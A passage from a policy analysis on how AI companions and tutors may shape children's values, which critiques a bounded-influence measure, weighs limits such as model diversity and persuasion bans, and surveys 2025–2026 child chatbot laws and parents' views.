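The conditions work better together than alone. Bob's conversion passes reflective endorsement, but his new beliefs are false and he is far from where he would otherwise have been. Nina's case is harder because loving competition is not a factual error. Much of the verdict on her companion therefore depends on bounded influence, which starts from

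gap at time t = distance between (average θ with the AI) and (average θ under the baseline)

The gaps must add up to no more than a fixed budget, and no single gap may reach a cap. Suppose Nina would have stayed at 50 on a scale of competitiveness, but her companion moves her to 52, 54 and then 56 over three months and keeps her there. The gaps add up to 12 after three months and 66 after a year. The total would exceed a budget of 60 in the twelfth month, even though she stopped changing after the third. Lasting changes therefore use up much more of the budget than brief ones, which seems right.

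The formula has two flaws that would be fairly easy to repair. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they may ever be from the baseline. A cap of 5 would rule out Nina's score of 56 even if she took ten years to reach it. The formula also compares averages, so if the companion were equally likely to raise her score by 20 points or lower it by 20, the average would stay at 50 and the measured influence would be zero.

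A more serious problem is that Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict or distance, where to set the limits, or which baseline to use. Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so the AI also has to infer them from behaviour that it may already have influenced. They describe these as open research questions and the framework as a starting point.

For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline could be a human tutor. This avoids the absurd result that teaching a child anything counts as excessive influence. But human tutors differ a lot, and those working in the 2040s will have grown up with AI. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction.

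Their proposal to make requirements stricter as a system's influence grows could be useful before anyone solves these problems. Regulators could begin with rough signs of influence, such as hours of use, whether the system remembers a child for years, and whether it presents itself as a friend. A spelling checker would then face far fewer requirements than an AI companion.

### Which practical limits would help?

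Reducing each system's influence could reduce drift more than proportionally. In the original cohort illustration, where AI learns directly from people's preferences, halving κ from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the eventual drift from 0.4 to 0.07, because each cohort also passes less of it on. But nobody knows whether halving the time children spend with AI would halve its influence, since an hour of advice about the future may influence a child more than ten hours of help with fractions.

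Variety helps only if the models differ. Suppose six equally popular models have training errors of the same typical size. If the errors are unrelated, their average will typically be 59% smaller than a single model's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average will typically be only 9% smaller. Since models from six companies had very similar effects on Americans' opinions, the second case is probably closer to the truth. Tutors that different countries or school systems built to their own public standards would add more variety than another commercial chatbot. Updating models more often helps them keep up with their users but won't remove a slant that every new version shares.

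Telling children that they are talking to a machine can prevent deception, but it may not reduce the machine's influence. Adults were swayed as much by moral advice from AI as by moral advice from humans, even though they trusted the humans more. It would be more useful for companies to disclose what a companion tends to encourage, as measured in experiments rather than as its designers intended. Parents could then choose between companions, and researchers could check the results.

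A limit on deliberate persuasion is better supported, because the lasting shifts in adults came from chatbots instructed to argue for a position. A rule against instructing children's chatbots to promote contested moral or political views would therefore target the kind of influence most likely to last. Regulators would still have to decide which views count as contested, and the rule wouldn't cover a scoreboard.

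### What do laws and company rules require?

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) attributes the recent wave of regulation to several high-profile tragedies involving companion chatbots. Australia, California and New York now have enforceable rules.

New York's governor signed the newest of these laws on 28 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), companies may not offer users under 18 chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or hold sexually explicit conversations. Violations can cost up to $25,000. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that the law covers 12 categories of unsafe features and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to check users' ages by several methods, including at least one that does not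 rely on government identification.

California passed its own laws in September. They require developers to publish annual assessments of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits, Xinhua reports. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) adds that they limit chatbot sessions. Australia's online safety regulator registered six industry codes in September 2025 that cover chatbots and AI companions, among other services, according to *AI chatbots and companions* from SickKids, a Canadian children's hospital. Canada relies on voluntary measures.

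Company rules have also become stricter. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its companions to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. In November 2025, Character.AI, a popular companion service, stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. A month later, OpenAI published principles for teenage users that put safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships.

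Nearly all of these provisions concern immediate harm. The ban on building emotional dependency comes closest to addressing value formation, because a child who depends on a companion is probably easier to influence. But Nina's companion could still make her competitive even if it reminded her that it was a machine, ended each session on time, never made her dependent and used none of the banned features that Xinhua and LaCasse describe. California's audits might be a better tool if auditors chose to compare the values of children who had used different versions of a product.

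Value formation is also a reason to regulate other chatbots as well as companions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds that the distinction between the two is not meaningful for policy. A pupil who uses a chatbot for homework can also ask it about her parents' divorce.

Campaigners want to go further. 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), a joint statement with many other organisations, warns that features encouraging prolonged use or emotional dependency may affect how children form their identities. It calls for companies to prove that a system is safe before children use it. Companies could do this for explicit content, which they can test for in weeks. But it would take a decade to prove that an AI companion has no bad effect on the values children hold as adults, and the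 company would have replaced the companion by then.

The statement also opposes training AI on children's data without informed consent and strict safeguards. Such a rule could keep many children's conversations and ratings out of training while they are young, but it wouldn't affect the ratings they give as adults.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues for parental controls over bans because families differ. It partly supports the CHATBOT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in April that would give parents a role in customising their children's chatbots. Parental control would preserve some variety, since families would choose different settings. But children whose parents never open the settings would get the company's defaults.

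### What do parents and experts want?

Yu and colleagues interviewed 26 American parents and specialists in developmental psychology, showing them real conversations between young people and characters on Character.AI. The interviews show what concerns people have but not how common those concerns are, because the sample was small and came from an online recruitment service.

Parents' concerns were more directly about values than most of the laws are. One parent objected that a character whose story resembled an affair undermined the importance of committed relationships, which she had tried to teach her children. Others disliked characters that treated casual sex as normal or encouraged secrecy. Experts worried more about social skills. One pointed out that a chatbot's "perfect responses" don't teach a teenager how to work through a conflict with a partner.

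Few participants wanted to ban everything. Romantic role-play was the most divisive subject, with twelve participants finding it acceptable under some conditions and six considering it wrong for anyone under 18. Participants suggested age ratings like those for films, and cards that disclose a character's age, values and likely behaviour. Some wanted monitoring that reflected the family's values. This would help parents pass on their values, but a teenager who was questioning those values might lose a private place to do so. Earlier research cited by Yu and colleagues found that 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star.

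Parents tended to react to a single alarming message, whereas experts looked for patterns over weeks or months. The experts' approach is better suited to detecting changes in values, which no single message would show. But experts wanted software to alert adults only in a crisis, while parents wanted alerts about sensitive topics such as sex, drugs and bullying. A child who slowly becomes more competitive may never trigger either kind of alert.
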